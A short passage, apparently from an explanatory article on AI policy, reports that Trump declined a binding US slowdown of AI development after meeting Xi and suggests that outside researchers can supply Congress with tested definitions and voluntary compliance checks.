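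The US government could make a slowdown binding on every American developer, but Trump has refused. Condon reports that after meeting Xi, Trump told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Outside researchers don't have the government's authority, but they can give Congress tested definitions to put into a bill and use voluntary checks to show that compliance can be measured.
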